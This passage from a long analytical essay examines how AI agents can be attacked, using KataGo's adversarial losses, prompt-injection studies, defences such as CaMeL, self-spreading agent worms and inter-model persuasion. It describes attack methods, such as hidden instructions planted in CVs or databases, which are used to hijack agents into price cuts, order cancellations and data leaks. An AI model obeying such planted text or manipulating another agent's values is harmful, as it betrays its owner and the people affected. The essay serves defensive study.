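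Later work has not settled the matter. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, this cut the attacker's chance of success from about 70 to 24 percent. But the attacker in those games was trained against a different program, so the test shows resistance to an old attack and is only weak evidence of resistance to a new one. KataGo moved to transformers in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that the new networks misread complicated fights less often. Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against newly trained attackers.

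Another proposed remedy is to train against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several such methods in a different two-player game. Most of the players were harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent, but a newly trained exploiter eventually won more than half its games against every one of them. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests programs that learned small games, mostly versions of poker, by playing themselves. An attacker removed chosen moves from the programs' options, and they did not recover with longer training. A Go opponent cannot do this, so the result is weaker evidence about Go, but it suggests that the problem extends beyond one program.

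### What the network had learned wrongly

David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed that the network miscounts liberties, the empty points next to a group. In a convolutional network, each point can add up the liberties on one side and pass the total to its neighbour on the other. This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree. In a ring, the total can travel back to where it started, so the network counts some liberties more than once. It might count twelve liberties for a ring that has six, and KataGo would then not try to rescue the group.

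Wu found that the error usually disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring and left the rest of the fight alone. This is good evidence that the ring causes the mistake but weaker evidence for the counting explanation, in which Wu had only a little over 70 percent confidence. The transformer program made the same kind of mistake, which is evidence against blaming the convolutional design. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the most likely remaining cause is training by self-play, though they say a much deeper transformer might do better.

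Self-play does little to correct a program's rare mistakes. Wu guessed that large rings in danger occur in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games. Even if KataGo lost every one of those games, learning to handle rings would raise its win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The real gain would be smaller, because its opponent is a copy that misjudges rings in the same way and doesn't deliberately attack them. An attacker who steers every game towards a ring exploits the same mistake and wins nearly every time.

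Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in Go means a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. But this doesn't guarantee that a real program gets close to that point with the training it receives. Other researchers had argued that in games like Go, cycles where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A become rare among strong players. KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo and amateurs beat the attacker, so there is at least one large exception.

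In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the follow-up research, Wu later explained why patches keep failing. Fights over rings differ in the size of the ring, the space inside it, the health of the group it encloses and much else, so the number of combinations is enormous. KataGo plays through plenty of ordinary fights in self-play, but what it learns from them carries over poorly to rings. Each attacker probably stops searching after it finds one or two of the remaining mistakes.

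The "gift" attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo gives up two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The rule almost never changes which move is best, and when Wu changed it, the network's estimates in these positions stayed the same. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so extra search fixes it more easily than it fixes the mistakes with rings.

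### Whether scale brings robustness

Tseng and colleagues define one kind of robustness as the least computing power that anyone needs to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. For a 50 percent share, this can't be more than KataGo's own training took, because an attacker can repeat that training and get an equally strong player, which would win half its games against KataGo. So a Go program can't gain the kind of advantage that a cipher gets from a longer key, which makes it much harder to break than to use. A digital mind reading messages might gain one, since the limit depends on both sides playing the same game, and Ash need not lose half its arguments with a copy of itself.

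KataGo is far from unbeatable, and its later versions are not much closer. Tseng and colleagues estimated how much compute it took to train each version and its attacker.

| KataGo version | KataGo's GPU-days | Attacker's GPU-days | Ratio | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 21,681 | 2,223 | 10% | 97% |
| May 2023 | 25,888 | 3,378 | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 | 33,482 | 4,476 | 13% | 65% |
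| May 2024 | 41,511 | 3,671 | 9% | 75% |

KataGo's training compute nearly doubled, while the attacker's stayed at about a tenth of it. (The first row gives 10 percent instead of the earlier 14 because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training took more compute.) The May 2024 attacker was developed from the May 2023 one with only 293 more GPU-days of training, while KataGo had trained for another 15,600. Nearly all of KataGo's extra training was ordinary play, so the comparison doesn't measure what a determined defender could do. But the result is what we would expect if general skill adds little robustness by itself.

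Research on other kinds of AI is mixed on whether scale makes systems robust. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that image-recognition systems become more robust with more data and larger networks, but that researchers in that field still concluded scale alone would not be enough. It also warns against drawing conclusions from experiments that fix the attacker's computing power, because many attacks work better with more.

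*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the computation it takes to make language models misbehave. Larger size gave models strong protection against computation-heavy attacks that use the model's internal workings to calculate a harmful input, but minimal protection against ready-made templates, which take little computation. Attackers could also save computation by developing an input on a smaller model and then using it on a larger one. If this holds generally, a digital mind that grows larger will mostly stop the attacks that already took the most computation, and a rival can switch to one that takes less.

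A defender can also spend more computation on each decision. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that the extra computation helps more when the attacked input resembles what the model saw in training, and that models already trained for robustness benefit more. Results in Go fit this pattern fairly well. Eight times as much search cut the separately trained attacker's win rate against the nine-round KataGo from 81 to 4 percent, but KataGo's May 2024 version still lost most of its games to a ring attack at 65,536 visits.

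### What KataGo could not do

Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues think Go programs should be easy to defend, because they are so strong, an opponent has only a few hundred legal moves, and they train entirely against an opponent trying to win. If Tseng and colleagues are right, Ash is more vulnerable than KataGo, because Birch can write anything in a message.

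But while KataGo has to answer every move, Ash can turn down any proposal in an area where it has little experience, though it would miss some honest trades. It would need a warning sign other than its own doubt, since KataGo put its chance of winning at 99 percent in games it was about to lose. The attacker's moves look absurd to a human, and strange behaviour from a rival that has nothing obvious to gain by it is a reasonable cue to break off.

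Ash can also check its judgement with a different method. A short conventional program that marks each point as it counts would never count a ring's liberties twice. Consulting other programs that had learned by self-play would not have helped, because they would also have judged the ring safe. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, have the same weakness as KataGo, and so did the transformer.

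KataGo's opponent had unlimited practice against a frozen copy. If Birch has a copy of Ash that it can rewind, it can practise in the same way, and Ash will see only the finished attack. Keeping its files secret would only partly protect Ash, because an attack developed against one system can work on others. The ring attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine learned the attack from game records and beat Leela Zero too. So if Ash came from a widely available AI model, Birch could practise on that model or on another built from it.

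Unlike the frozen KataGo, Ash can keep learning after a defeat, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update themselves while an attacker is still probing. That helps only if Ash survives the first defeat. To avoid that defeat, Ash could attack copies of itself before Birch does and train against the attacks that succeed. This is the nine-round method, and in that experiment finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

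## Language-model agents that read text written by an attacker

KataGo's opponents could lure it into bad moves but couldn't give it instructions. A language-model agent receives its instructions as text and also reads text written by strangers. If Ash ran on such a model, Birch could try hiding instructions in an ordinary message about batteries, an attack called prompt injection. Preventing this is harder than it first looks.

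### Instructions and data in one stream

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with an older, similar-looking attack in his December 2025 blog post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a website takes whatever name a visitor types and pastes it into an SQL command to look up that customer. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database run it, and may be able to read or change everything in it.

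Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the user's input separately, and the database never treats that input as a command. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

A language model has no separate place for untrusted text. It receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The user's request and a stranger's email are both part of that sequence. David C gives the example of a company that asks a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may comply. Developers can train a model to give the user's words priority, or put markers around outside text, but these measures reduce the chance that the model will obey the stranger without eliminating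 it.

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if someone without authority can trick it into using its own authority for them. They can usually fix such a program, but David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" and that prompt injection may never be stopped as completely as SQL injection was.

### Twelve defences and attackers who adapted

Many researchers have published defences with impressive results. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The original papers on most of these reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Ten of the defences guard against prompt injection, and the other two against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden material out of a model.

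The earlier tests had mostly reused a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly proposes text, scores how close it came to working, and uses the best attempts to write new ones. In one version, a language model made 160 tries at a single target, in 32 sessions of five rounds each, and learned from its scores. In another, over 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

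| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate the user's words from outside text | over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to follow the user rather than the data | 96% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on separate slots for request and data | 100% |
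| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A second model screens the text | over 90% |
| PIGuard | A second model screens the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a test model from repeating a secret | 100% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a dummy request and looks for repeated actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Several of these tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles email, payments, chat and travel bookings while attackers plant instructions in what it reads. AgentDojo's standard attacks had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2 percent of the time against MetaSecAlign. The two jailbreak defences did no better than the others, as adaptive attacks succeeded against them 98 and 100 percent of the time.

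The human competitors beat all 40 of their challenges. The automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases on a subset of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a good score against a fixed list of attacks is very little evidence of security, because a defence can learn to stop those particular attacks. KataGo's developers had a similar experience with the ring attack.

The study does not show how much effort an ordinary attacker would need, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed a lot of computing power and let the attacker see the screening models' confidence scores. They still recommend screening as one layer of defence, since it stops unsophisticated attacks. David C adds that attackers usually have to refine an attack on the target, so an agent's owner who logs failed actions may notice the early attempts. But Ash would get no such warning if Birch practised on a copy of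 it.

### Rates for models of 2026

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. In July 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 on a test by the security company Gray Swan, which used 1,130 distinct attacks in 28 scenarios. Attackers succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 percent of the time with fifteen, according to thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a figure for Claude Fable 5.

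| Model | Attacker's success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |

If each attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.2 percent chance of success, at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed about 3 percent of the time. The test's lower figure suggests that the weakness is concentrated in certain situations, which a patient attacker would look for. The test also seems to draw on a ready-made collection of attacks, and Nasr and colleagues' results give reason to expect that attackers who adapt would succeed more often.

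When Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as an agent that operates a web browser, attacks succeeded 3.7 percent of the time against the model alone. None succeeded in 129 scenarios with Auto Mode on, which scans incoming text for hidden instructions and separately reviews risky actions. If the scenarios were independent, a true success rate of 2.3 percent would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Heaton (2026) recounts that a firm commissioned by Anthropic tested Anthropic's coding agent in Auto Mode and found no successful attacks in 72 scenarios of ten runs each. Heaton adds that an outside researcher then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 percent of a small number of tries.

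Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes an automated adaptive attacker that OpenAI trained to break other models while they trained to resist it. This resembled the nine-round arms race with KataGo but used far more computing power. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in only a small share of the same scenarios. Less than a year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found people more effective than automated search.

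Training against GPT-Red made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the attacker addresses the model instead of hiding instructions in something it reads. The model's 20 percent failure rate on Gray Swan's test isn't directly comparable, because that test uses a different kind of attack and allows fifteen attempts. Still, the gap is a reason not to judge a model by how well it resists the attacker it trained against. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that the company's latest models have already reached the top of the commonly used robustness tests, which means those tests can no longer reveal much.

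OpenAI also set GPT-Red against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised in a simulation and then approached the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of one item to 50 cents, list an expensive new item at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. This supports the worry that Birch could practise on an imitation of Ash, since a simulation was close enough for GPT-Red.

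Repeated attempts also help attackers who simply talk to a model. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that in tests by the network company Cisco, the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7 percent for single messages to 24.7 percent for longer conversations. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 3.6 to 16.2 percent. However, three Amazon models resisted attacks better in the longer conversations. Ash would probably have thousands of conversations with Birch over the years.

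Developers don't claim to have solved the problem. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve it. The programmer Simon Willison argued in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that stopping 95 percent of attacks is a failing grade in web security. An attacker who can easily try again will soon find the other 5 percent. David C advises organisations not to use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. He recommends spending more effort on ordinary software that limits what the system can do, and less on keeping hostile text away from the model.

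### CaMeL

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes designing agents so that, once they have read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences. The best-known attempt at this is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It uses ordinary language models and puts the protection in the software around them. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

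Suppose Ash tells a CaMeL agent to read Birch's latest message and send Birch the power it asks for, up to 50 kilowatt-hours.

1. A "privileged" language model sees Ash's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not Birch's message. It writes a short program that fetches the message, finds the amount, checks that it is no more than 50, and sends the power.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, carries out these steps. It stores Birch's message without ever showing it to the privileged model.
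3. When a step requires understanding the message, a "quarantined" language model reads it and returns an answer in a fixed form, in this case a number. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything it works out from Birch's message carries the same label.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against Ash's rules and blocks the action if it breaks one.

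If Birch hides an order to hand over the whole battery in its message, the quarantined model may obey it. But the model can only return a number, and the program rejects any number above 50. Birch's text can't add a step to the program, because the program already exists when the quarantined model reads the text.

Birch can still influence the number. If Birch needs 10 kilowatt-hours, it might get 50 by sending a misleading message. Separating the two models does not prevent this, so Ash has to rely on the labels. For example, Ash could forbid the agent to send power to any address it learned from a message.

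### What CaMeL leaves undone

On AgentDojo, CaMeL reduces successful attacks almost to zero and, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), completes 67 percent of the tasks under its strictest rules. How much the defense reduces task completion depends heavily on the kind of work. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that an agent can fully plan 91 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks in advance. They built 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that require replanning. Each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. The researchers tested 560 combinations of a task and an attack.

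| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | 55% | 28% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 2% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

These figures are for agents that used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. CaMeL also completed no tasks with the other models tested. DRIFT starts with a plan as CaMeL does but can revise it, and it keeps some of the usefulness that CaMeL loses. PIGuard tends to treat helpful instructions as attacks. Li and colleagues say their attacks are fairly weak against the newest models, so the right-hand column probably makes every defence look better than it is, except CaMeL, whose protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

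When a task can be planned in advance, better models lose less performance under CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on 112 multi-step professional tasks. With CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models are better at writing programs that handle information the model hasn't seen, but no model can write a step for an opportunity it doesn't know exists.

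*CaMeLoT* adds a check before the program runs. It translates the program into a simplified map of its possible steps, and a tool called a model checker then checks every path through the map for violations of a rule. Ash could, for example, require an earlier copy's approval before any power leaves the battery. If a path breaks the rule, the tool returns that path and the privileged model rewrites the program. The agent finds a bad plan before acting on it, though it will sometimes reject a safe one because the map is simplified.

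CaMeL also has limits that better planning would not remove. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company and propose additions to CaMeL, point out that it trusts the user's request completely. If Birch talks Ash into making a foolish request, CaMeL will carry it out. It also doesn't check the text it returns. An agent that summarises Birch's letter for Ash may repeat a misleading line, and Ash may act on it.

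Secrets can also leak indirectly. If the number of times a program contacts an outside computer depends on how much power Ash has left, Birch can count the contacts to infer how much remains. If CaMeL asks its owner to approve every doubtful action, the owner may start approving them without reading. Ash might be more patient than a human, but Birch could still deliberately waste its time with approval requests.

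### Messages between agents

Ash might run several agents, one to read messages, one to manage the batteries and one to plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each of them with CaMeL doesn't protect the group. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a second agent to fetch job applicants' details from a database, then asked a third to send a summary to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents never exposed the instruction to their privileged models, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as trustworthy, so it followed the planted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

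The researchers proved that this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data. In every such hierarchy, some request will let that data change what the agents do. The proof assumes only that agents can pass on what their tools return, which is a basic function of a team.

The repair gives agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data, and the interpreter does not put anything from a tool into the instruction channel. In tests on five models, with 949 attacks per model, the average success rate was 12.9 percent with no protection, 0.2 percent with separate CaMeL agents and zero with the repair. This is close to what parameterised queries did for databases. But the repair works because one owner controls every agent and makes them all use the same interpreter. Birch's agents don't have to use it, so Ash would have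 to treat everything they send as data.

A hostile message could also copy itself, as two earlier projects summarised in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) showed. Morris II used text that makes an AI application reproduce it and pass it on, and Prompt Infection spread instructions directly from one language model to another. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that also writes itself into an agent's settings, so that the agent obeys it each time it starts. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* argues that reading can be more dangerous than writing for these agents, whereas ordinary computer security focuses mainly on who can change a file.

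If each compromised agent sends such a message to n others, and each recipient obeys it with probability p, the attack grows when n × p is more than 1. At the 36 percent rate that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured for an unprotected GPT-4.1, three recipients are enough. At the 0.2 percent measured for one attempt on Opus 5, each agent would have to reach more than 500 others. Neither test used messages that copy themselves, and agents often reword what they pass on, which may spoil the copies. The evidence so far shows that such attacks can spread among vulnerable agents, but there is little evidence about how well they would spread among careful ones.

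Ash's own copies are the most exposed group because they share the same weaknesses, have good reason to trust one another, and would receive the message from a familiar sender.

### Letting a rival's messages matter

David C recommends a simple rule from an online exchange between Willison and another programmer. When a language model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The part of Ash that reads Birch's mail could then do only what Ash would let Birch do directly. A kernel like seL4 could enforce this, and Birch would gain nothing by hijacking that part.

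This works well for routine trade. Ash and Birch could agree on a form with blanks for the amount, the price and the date, and the quarantined part of Ash would fill it in from whatever Birch wrote. But Birch's most valuable messages won't fit a form agreed in advance. If Birch reports that a fire is approaching Ash's northern panels, Ash needs to change its plan. CaMeL is built to prevent this kind of change, which is why it completed none of Li and colleagues' tasks.

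How freely Ash should act on such messages depends on how much it would lose from a mistake and how often Birch can try. Suppose Ash gains 1 unit of electricity a week by dealing freely with Birch and would lose 100 units in a successful hijack. With one attempt a week and Opus 5's measured rate of 0.2 percent, Ash expects to lose 0.2 units a week, so it should deal. With fifteen attempts a week, the rate is 2.0 percent, so Ash expects to lose 2 units and should refuse. If Ash limits the damage from any one hijack to 10 units, the expected loss falls back to 0.2 units, and it should deal again. An adaptive attacker would succeed more often than these rates, so Ash should set the limit lower than this calculation suggests.

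Ash can also use a message to choose where to look, then act only on what it sees. When Birch reports a fire, for example, Ash can point its own camera at the northern panels. Birch might use false alarms to waste Ash's time, but it couldn't use them to take Ash's power. The method works only when there is something Ash can check for itself, so it won't help Ash judge a promise about what Birch will do next year or a proposal that the two of them merge. It also offers no protection against a message that changes what Ash wants.

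## Arguments that change another agent's values

An agent that obeys a hidden instruction still has its old goals, so it can regret the mistake and repair the damage, but an agent whose values have changed will not want to. A rival can change an agent's values without hidden instructions, and perhaps without ever lying. Years of friendly conversation about what makes a life worthwhile might be enough.

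Dai raised this danger in 2018 with human victims in mind. He expected a world with many AI systems, some loyal to particular owners and some with goals of their own. Anyone in that world would have a strong incentive to use AI to shift other people's values in a convenient direction, even if the victims lost more than the manipulator gained. He thought attackers would have the advantage, and his reasons seem to apply to digital minds too.

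### Why attack looks easier than defence

An AI system learns a task more easily when its attempts can be scored. Manipulation is easy to score, because the attacker can check whether the target now professes the new values or acts in the attacker's interest. A defensive system would need a score that separates manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and Dai saw no clear way to produce one.

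Suppose Birch sends Ash an essay arguing that a mind devoted only to mathematics is missing something. A month later, Ash is giving a third of its power to the wetland pumps. Birch can measure its success in kilowatt-hours. Ash would like to know whether it has become wiser or Birch has fooled it, but it has no similar way to measure that.

Dai pointed out that Ash could only stop listening to a rival's arguments by cutting off everyone, since a friend may unknowingly pass them on. Cutting everyone off would also harm Ash's moral development, which depends partly on hearing from others.

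Agents with simple values avoid this problem. Someone who cares only about making civilisation as technologically advanced as possible sees no need for further moral development, and can tell an AI assistant to block any message that might change their mind. Someone with complicated values, who suspects that some of them are mistaken, would lose the chance to correct them by giving that order. Dai therefore expected simple agents to do better both at changing others' values and at protecting their own. He added that AIs might avoid such contests by merging, though the terms would probably reflect who was winning.

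The same harm can happen without an attacker. An AI that sincerely tries to find out what a person most wants will look for the options that appeal most strongly, and some of those will appeal for bad reasons, as an addictive game does. It might also come up with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Birch could harm Ash this way by accident, even if it wanted only to help Ash reflect.

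### The replies to Dai

Dai compared human values to image-recognition programs. Since those programs fail on carefully chosen pictures, he saw no reason why human values should not fail on carefully chosen situations and arguments. An AI safety researcher replied that the comparison was weaker than it looked. People can reason explicitly and often know the limits of their knowledge, so they should be able to notice when a situation is misleading their intuitions. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very unlike those humans evolved in, whereas image programs fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they learned from.

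Dai partly agreed, saying that intuition and reasoning check each other and that people feel confused when the two conflict. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards a conclusion they already wanted, or a person's confidence in one can be strong enough to override the other. He suggested that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults might be cases where humans had already got past this safeguard, and doubted that it would survive an attacker with far more power to search for weaknesses.

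Christiano accepted that people behave badly on some inputs, judged by their own idealised standards, but asked what else the comparison was meant to show. He thought the details of the problem and the available remedies were quite different in the two cases. Dai answered that the comparison had changed his estimate of how common the failures are. He had thought human judgement was mostly sound, with rare failures, and now suspected that it was sound only in a small region of possible situations. Christiano agreed that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating values. They disagreed mildly about how urgent the problem was compared with making AI systems try to do what their users want, which Christiano thought was a better use of his own time.

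Another participant asked how values could be vulnerable at all, since a value system is its own standard of right and wrong. Dai had no formal answer, but he thought that most people's values lead to more or less random judgments about sufficiently strange situations, and that a random judgment should not count as what someone really valued.

Defining value corruption as a change that the agent would have rejected beforehand avoids part of this difficulty, because it judges the change by the agent's earlier values. But those values can be wrong. A slave owner in 1800 might have rejected the change of heart that an abolitionist later brought about, and few people today would call that change corruption.

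### Recognising a manipulative message

In a later exchange with Dai, Christiano described a future in which automated systems read each message first and warn the recipient about its likely effects. He thought recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. If Birch writes a thousand messages and sends the one it expects to work best, an equally capable filter can predict the same effect and warn Ash.

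Suppose Ash thinks there is a 30 percent chance that wetlands matter more than mathematics. Each side has ten good arguments, and each argument, taken alone, should multiply or divide the odds by 1.5. Birch presents only its own ten. If Ash takes them at face value, the odds rise from 3:7 to about 25:1, or 96 percent, although every argument was fair. If Ash knows that Birch would have sent those ten arguments whichever side was right, Ash learns nothing new by receiving them and should stay at 30 percent. More generally, a reasoner who knows everything the attacker knows can't expect a message to shift its view in a particular direction, because its view would already have shifted. A shift that Birch could predict and Ash could not therefore suggests that something has gone wrong.

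Birch could be subtler by choosing among remarks that anyone might make. Suppose an ordinary remark about wetlands raises or lowers Ash's odds by about 10 percent, with equal probability. Before each message, Birch drafts ten such remarks and sends the most favourable. If the effects follow a bell curve, the best of ten raises the odds by about 17 percent on average. After 20 messages, Ash's confidence has risen from 30 to about 90 percent, though no single message looked unusual.

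Christiano expected a defender to notice the pattern. In this example it would show after about four messages, when Ash's confidence has reached 44 percent, because ordinary remarks would produce such a steady drift only about once in a thousand conversations. But Ash can't see the drafts that Birch threw away, and Ash's confidence would also move steadily in one direction if Birch were right and honestly explaining why. Christiano thought this ambiguity arises mainly when the right conclusion depends on knowledge that others have and the defender lacks. Questions about values will often depend on such knowledge, since few minds can work them out alone.

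Dai saw a further problem with filters that flag unexpected opinions. People who had honestly changed their minds might keep quiet once they learned that speaking up would get them flagged. Moral progress would then depend on which opinions the filters treated as normal, so errors in the filters could become permanent. Christiano's answer was to postpone most moral deliberation until a dangerous period of rapid technological change had passed. This is sensible if the period is short, but two rivals on an island may never reach a time when neither can gain by persuading the other.

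### Fixed goals and uncertain ones

Christiano's essay on the strategy-stealing assumption considers a broader form of the same question. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use a similar one and gain about as much. For example, if Birch builds more panels, Ash can too. Agents would then keep roughly the share of influence they started with, whatever their values.

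Persuasion is one way the strategy-stealing assumption might fail. Where other people's support matters, an agent gains by having values that are easy to argue for. Christiano also worried that people would hand their resources to some AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. Dai objected that people can't copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand.

Copying a rival's strategy also fails if one side is easier to persuade. Suppose Ash and Birch each send the other one persuasive message a week. Each message to Ash has a 2 percent chance of changing its values, and Birch's values never change. They follow the same strategy, but after a year there is a 65 percent chance that Ash is working for Birch's goals (1 − 0.98^52 ≈ 0.65).

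Birch might be immune to such arguments because its goal is fixed and explicit. An agent like this judges every possible change, including changes to itself, by its current goal. Suppose an essay contains information worth 10 units to the agent but has a 5 percent chance of changing what the agent wants, which would be a loss of 1,000 units by its current goal. The expected loss is 50 units, more than the information is worth, so the agent would not read the essay.

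Ash isn't sure that its present values are right, so it can't treat every conversion as a loss. Let q be the chance that, if Ash is converted, it is because the essay is correct. Suppose a correct conversion gains 1,000 units and a mistaken one loses 1,000. Reading the essay is then worth 10 + 50 × (2q − 1) units, which is positive when q is more than 0.4. Ash's decision depends on how likely a persuasive argument from Birch is to be true, which neither Dai nor Christiano knew how to measure reliably. A mind that learns its values from others is more directly exposed, because it treats what they tell it as evidence about what to want.

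A fixed goal doesn't protect an agent from false beliefs. If Birch cares only about wetlands, Ash could convince it that mathematics will soon produce a better pump. But Birch will still want wetlands, so it will cut off the power when no pump appears. A fixed goal also isn't much use to an agent that started with the wrong one, and present AI systems don't have fixed goals.

### Language models persuading one another

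The largest reported changes come from experiments in which one model argues with another. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model about moral dilemmas and about whether to help with possibly harmful requests. The model then spent ten rounds either debating a second model or listening to it try a particular persuasion technique, such as offering facts or appealing to empathy, and answered the same questions again. The researchers also gave the model tasks in which its choice of tool implied taking a side, and had a third model judge which side it took.

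| Model | Stated view changed, debate | Actions changed, debate | Stated view changed, persuasion | Actions changed, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

Actions changed as well as answers, but the changes did not match closely. GPT-5's answers changed more than its actions, while the reverse was true of Claude Sonnet 4. In both models, answers tended to change in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A mind that monitors itself by asking what it believes may therefore miss changes in its behaviour that continue after its opinions seem settled.

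The figures measure how easily a model's values change, whatever the direction, so some of the changes may have been improvements. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused the harmful requests and was then more likely to convince its partner that they were harmful. If GPT-5 became more cautious after such a conversation, most people would not call that corruption.

Models also shifted when nobody was trying to persuade them. After reading political texts of up to 80,000 words, Grok 4 changed its answer on 27.2 percent of survey questions. In a smaller test with conservative texts, blanking out the 10 to 200 sentences most relevant to a question left the shift at 83 to 90 percent, compared with 90 percent for the full text. The general tone or framing seems to have caused the shift. A filter that checked each of Birch's claims for accuracy could miss this kind of influence.

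Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Propagation*, give a reason to be careful with such numbers. They asked small models for their position on 56 controversial questions, presented a case for the opposite position, asked eight unrelated questions, and then asked for the models' position again. They also ran a baseline that used no persuasive tactic.

| Model | Changed and stayed changed, no tactic | Changed and stayed changed, five persuasive tactics |
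|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 52% | 63–69% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 33% | 42–46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 66–81% |

The tactics made the first two models 9 to 18 percentage points more likely to change their positions, and the third less likely. Most of the changes would therefore have happened without skilled persuasion, which suggests that these models held their positions very loosely. Testing whether Birch could change a firmly held value would require a model that has such a value.

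Jeong and colleagues then gave agents unrelated work after a persuasive conversation. Persuaded agents spent 56 percent longer on web research and visited 16.3 percent more sites, while on programming tasks they worked faster and made larger revisions. The agents most open to persuasion did not reliably change the most. These changes in behaviour were side effects that did not serve the persuader's cause, but an owner who checked only the finished report might not notice them.

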